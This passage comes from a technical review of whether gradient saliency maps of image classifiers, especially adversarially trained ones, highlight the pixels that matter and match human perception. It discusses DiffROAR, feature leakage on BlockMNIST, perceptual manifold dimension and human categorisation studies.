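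Whether Guided Backpropagation passes a sanity check may depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, because their maps highlighted that object and differed visibly from those of a random network. In an image of a single digit on a black background, a map's bright pixels can fall in only a few places, so maps from very different networks can look alike.

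Passing these tests shows only that a gradient depends on the weights and the labels, not that its largest entries mark the pixels that matter. Adebayo and colleagues also tested only ordinary networks. It would be useful to test a robust network trained on shuffled labels, since its gradients might still look like objects.

### Do large gradient entries mark useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradient entries are more relevant to the prediction. They trained a network, ranked the pixels of every picture by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and made two new datasets. One kept only the top fraction $k$ of pixels in each picture and set the rest to zero, and the other kept only the bottom fraction $k$. They then trained a new network of the same design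 on each dataset and compared test accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top } k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

If the network trained on the top tenth reached 50 per cent accuracy and the one trained on the bottom tenth reached 60, DiffROAR would be $-10$ points, and the ranking would be worse than a random one, which scores zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on mostly black pictures, so its accuracy could drop just because they are unfamiliar.

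For ordinary networks, the results varied by dataset. On photographs of house numbers, DiffROAR was positive at every fraction $k$ below 100 per cent. On small pictures of clothing, the gradients did no better than a random ranking for most values of $k$. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever $k$ was below 40 per cent, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradient entries were less useful than those with the smallest.

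Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the size of the perturbation allowed in training. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with gradients of the loss, so the pattern cannot come from a term that all the logits share.

DiffROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the selected pixels, but the original network may have used different information. The positions of the selected pixels can also carry information about the class. If a robust network's largest gradient entries trace the outline of a ship, a new network could recognise the ship from the positions of those pixels, whatever their values.

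Bordt and colleagues found another reason for caution when they used an earlier version of the test, which also removes pixels and retrains. They ranked the pixels of the small generated digits by how close a change in each pixel is to being tangent to the data manifold. This ranking doesn't use the classifier, yet it identified useful pixels better than any explanation method they tried. A method can therefore score well using only knowledge of the data when everything that varies in the dataset is relevant.

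### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square patch with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks relied on the digit.

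The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call it feature leakage when the gradient at one picture also marks places where the relevant object appears in other pictures.

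A simplified problem shows how this comes about. Each picture has ten pixels. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and all the others are zero. The classifier

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

is always right, and its gradient is 1 on each of the first five pixels, although only one of them carries the label in any given picture. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer network with the largest possible margin can behave in the same way. In their theorem, the gradient of the loss is equally large on every block where the signal could appear and zero on the blocks where it never does.

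This gradient is correct as a derivative, since the classifier's output would change if a second pixel rose from zero. But people usually want a map to show what decided the output for this picture, and the gradient doesn't show that.

The same example shows why robust training can remove the leakage. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.35 can move the sum by $5\times0.35=1.75$, enough to reverse the label. A classifier that ignores small values resists this attack:

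$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\max(x_i-0.5,\,0)-\max(-x_i-0.5,\,0)\big].$$

The attack can lower the pixel that carries the label from 1 to 0.65, which still contributes to the classifier's output, while the other pixels reach at most 0.35 and contribute nothing. The gradient of this classifier is 1 on that pixel and 0 elsewhere. In experiments on this problem, the gradients of an adversarially trained two-layer network singled out the same pixel. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in general.

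BlockMNIST also fits the view that robust training removes sensitivity normal to the data manifold. In pictures close to one with the digit on top, the digit can slant or thicken, but the patch below never changes. Any gradient on the patch is therefore normal to the manifold, and robust training can remove it without loss of accuracy. If the irrelevant block instead contained something that varies, such as a random handwritten letter, slanting that letter would produce another possible picture. A network that wrongly responded to the letter could then have a gradient tangent to the manifold. Bordt and colleagues warn that the tangent space is a poor guide to importance whenever pictures contain irrelevant objects.

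### A distractor in a known place

Srinivas and colleagues used a similar dataset to test their hypothesis that robust networks are insensitive to the distractor. Each image contained one MNIST digit and a distractor, the letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. They trained one ResNet18 normally and one adversarially, then added noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared how strongly each network's output changed.

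The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network, and its gradients were recognisable. Srinivas and colleagues count this as evidence that the gradients of robust networks lie on the signal manifold.

In the experiment, robust training lowered sensitivity to an irrelevant object relative to the relevant one. But the irrelevant object, a letter "A", was the same in every picture, so noise on it leaves both the data manifold and the signal manifold. A network that was insensitive to everything off the data manifold would give the same result. Using a letter that varied from picture to picture would distinguish the two explanations.

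### Backgrounds that predict the label

In both datasets the irrelevant object was unrelated to the label, which is often not the case in real collections of photographs. If most cows in a collection stand on grass and most camels on sand, the ground helps to predict the animal. The ground is then part of the signal, as Srinivas and colleagues define it, and the ideal classifier for that collection uses it.

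Suppose two numbers describe a picture of a cow or a camel, $x_1$ for the animal and $x_2$ for the ground. Both are normally distributed with variance 1, around $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, and they are independent given the animal. The ideal log-odds of cow against camel are $2x_1+2x_2$, with gradient $(2,2)$. A classifier that uses these log-odds is right 92 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for one that uses only $x_1$. If the cows are instead on sand and the camels on grass, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while the second's stays at 84 per cent.

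The tangent fraction is the same for both classifiers. The pictures vary in both the animal and the ground, so the gradients $(2,2)$ and $(2,0)$ are both tangent to the data manifold. Robust training does not favour the animal over the ground, because the two numbers are equally informative and, by symmetry, a penalty or an attack that treats all directions alike shrinks the response to both equally. If the ground were the stronger cue, robust training could favour it, as it favoured the one strong pixel in the example by Tsipras and colleagues.

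A person looking at the gradient map may still notice that much of it lies on the grass. The map then helps because the person knows what a cow is, and neither the network nor the data manifold can supply that knowledge. A recognisable patch of grass in the map would count as perceptual alignment under a loose definition, even though it reveals the problem.

### What networks accept far from photographs

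The tangent fraction describes an infinitely small neighbourhood of real images. Adversarial training reaches only slightly further. On CIFAR-10, a limit of $8/255$ per pixel allows a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{3072}\cdot 8/255\approx1.74$ from the original image, while two images of random pixels are typically about 23 apart.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied what networks do in the rest of this space. They defined a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They sampled from it by starting with random pixels and following the input gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 0.9.

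They then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread over. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along perpendicular axes:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

One measure gives 3 when the variance is equal in three directions and zero elsewhere, but only 1.4 when the variances are 10, 1 and 1. The other uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours, which is typically about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.001 in 500. With limited samples, it underestimates high dimensions.

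The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network with 94.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for natural images of one class. The neighbour measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar numbers, which were as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

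Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Even for the most robust networks, it was about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the neighbour estimate.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of the classes | What the samples looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Noise |
| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog) and 289 (horse) | These two classes recognisable |
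| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog) and 80 (deer) | These three classes recognisable |

The network with 43.2 per cent robust accuracy matters most for the question of alignment. Aggarwal and colleagues found that far weaker adversarial training than this network received is enough to make gradients at real photographs recognisable. Yet following this network's gradient from random pixels produced noise that it confidently labelled as a dog or a frog. Santurkar and colleagues got recognisable pictures from a robust classifier partly because they started from a blurry average of the class, which is much closer to the data than random pixels are.

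Salvatore and colleagues propose that the size of these sets causes adversarial examples. If a flat set extends in $d$ of $D$ directions, a random picture can reach it only by moving in the other $D-d$. They calculate that the squared length of this move averages $(D-d)/6$, which is about 510 for $d=10$ and 2 for $d=3{,}060$. In the 18 networks, the measured distance from random pixels to the set also fell as the set's dimension rose.

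Strictly speaking, however, each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, including the most robust. If a continuous network gives an input a probability above 0.9, it also does so for every input close enough to it, in all directions. The participation ratio measures the spread of the samples, which depends on where the search starts. Random pixels alone have a participation ratio of 3,072. An ordinary network becomes confident after a small change to the starting noise, so the samples keep almost all of that noise. A robust network requires a larger change, which removes more of it. The reported link between low dimension and long distance is partly a consequence of this procedure.

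The comparison with people is also uneven, because the estimate for natural images covers only photographs. People recognise cats in drawings and noisy photographs too, so the set of pictures that people call a cat is much larger than the set of cat photographs. The main finding doesn't depend on either number. Ordinary networks, and most robust ones, are confident about pictures that look like pure noise to a person, and aligned gradients at photographs don't reveal this.

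### Do robust networks share people's categories?

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies that found robust networks resemble human vision more than ordinary ones do. In studies by Feather and colleagues (2023) and by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), images optimised to control the outputs or internal activity of adversarially trained networks had effects that carried over to people. Similar images also changed the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) generated small pictures on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people's answers tended to match the robust network's.

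This is good evidence that robust networks respond to some of the changes people notice. But a network and a person can both classify a picture pushed far toward "dog" as a dog, even if their boundaries between dogs and other animals differ. Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for pictures near where robust networks disagree.

They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, such as "lion" and "race car", they searched for a picture that one classifier confidently gave the first label and the other confidently gave the second. They found 1,008 such pictures by searching the outputs of the image generator BigGAN, so that the pictures would contain object-like forms instead of noise. Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 pictures, so every picture received ten judgments.

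| Networks | Pictures | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Made to set that classifier against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The four classifiers | Made with the other three classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |

On the pictures in the first row, the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten people agreed on.

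The values near 50 per cent are not very surprising, because the two classifiers in a pair always assign opposite labels, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be about 50 per cent, but a single classifier could still have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences matched one of the classifiers, that classifier reached 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. No classifier came close with real people, so none of them has people's category boundaries.

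The 17 further classifiers are a fairer measure of the general gap because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed 81.3 per cent of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often. Two of the 17 are Swin networks by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who found that gradients concentrated on edges in the robust Swin networks they examined. These figures would be higher for ordinary photographs, since the search kept only pictures on which strong classifiers disagree.

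Reznik and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their results do not directly show that a model can have aligned gradients without human-like categories. But they suggest a reason why this would happen. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its answer the same within a small distance of each training picture. The training objective does not specify where between a lion and a race car the answer should change.

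### Between labelling and modelling pictures

Training a network to model the images might constrain it in those intermediate regions, as Reznik and colleagues suggest. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects the match with people. They used joint energy-based models, in which a coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between training only on labels ($\alpha=0$) and training only on the density of the images ($\alpha=1$). They kept the network design and data the same within each comparison, whereas earlier studies had usually compared generators and classifiers that differed in both.

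The best match with people came at an intermediate $\alpha$ on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Image regions that people find informative | About 0.3 |
| Similarity of distorted pictures, and how glossy a surface looks | 0.5–0.6 |
| Errors on altered photographs, and use of shape against texture | 0.5–0.6 |
| Spread of people's answers on ambiguous pictures | About 0.8 |

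The network at $\alpha=1$ fails partly because it is trained only on the density, so it never learns which logit belongs to which class and cannot match people on tasks that require naming objects. The comparison with $\alpha=0$ is more informative. Relative to that baseline, adding some density training helped on every benchmark, though a large gap to people remained on some. The best mixed networks decided by shape in nearly 70 per cent of the pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, while people do so in about 96 per cent. Chang Ortega and colleagues did not test their networks on pictures made to provoke disagreement.

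The benchmark on informative regions is the most relevant of the six to gradient maps. People had clicked on the parts of each photograph that helped them recognise the object, and Chang Ortega and colleagues compared these clicks with maps of the regions that mattered most to the network. The maps were scattered at $\alpha=0$ and concentrated on the object at $\alpha=0.3$. Above 0.3, they became less focused and less like the regions people chose, even though the networks' reliance on shape kept rising and became more like people's.
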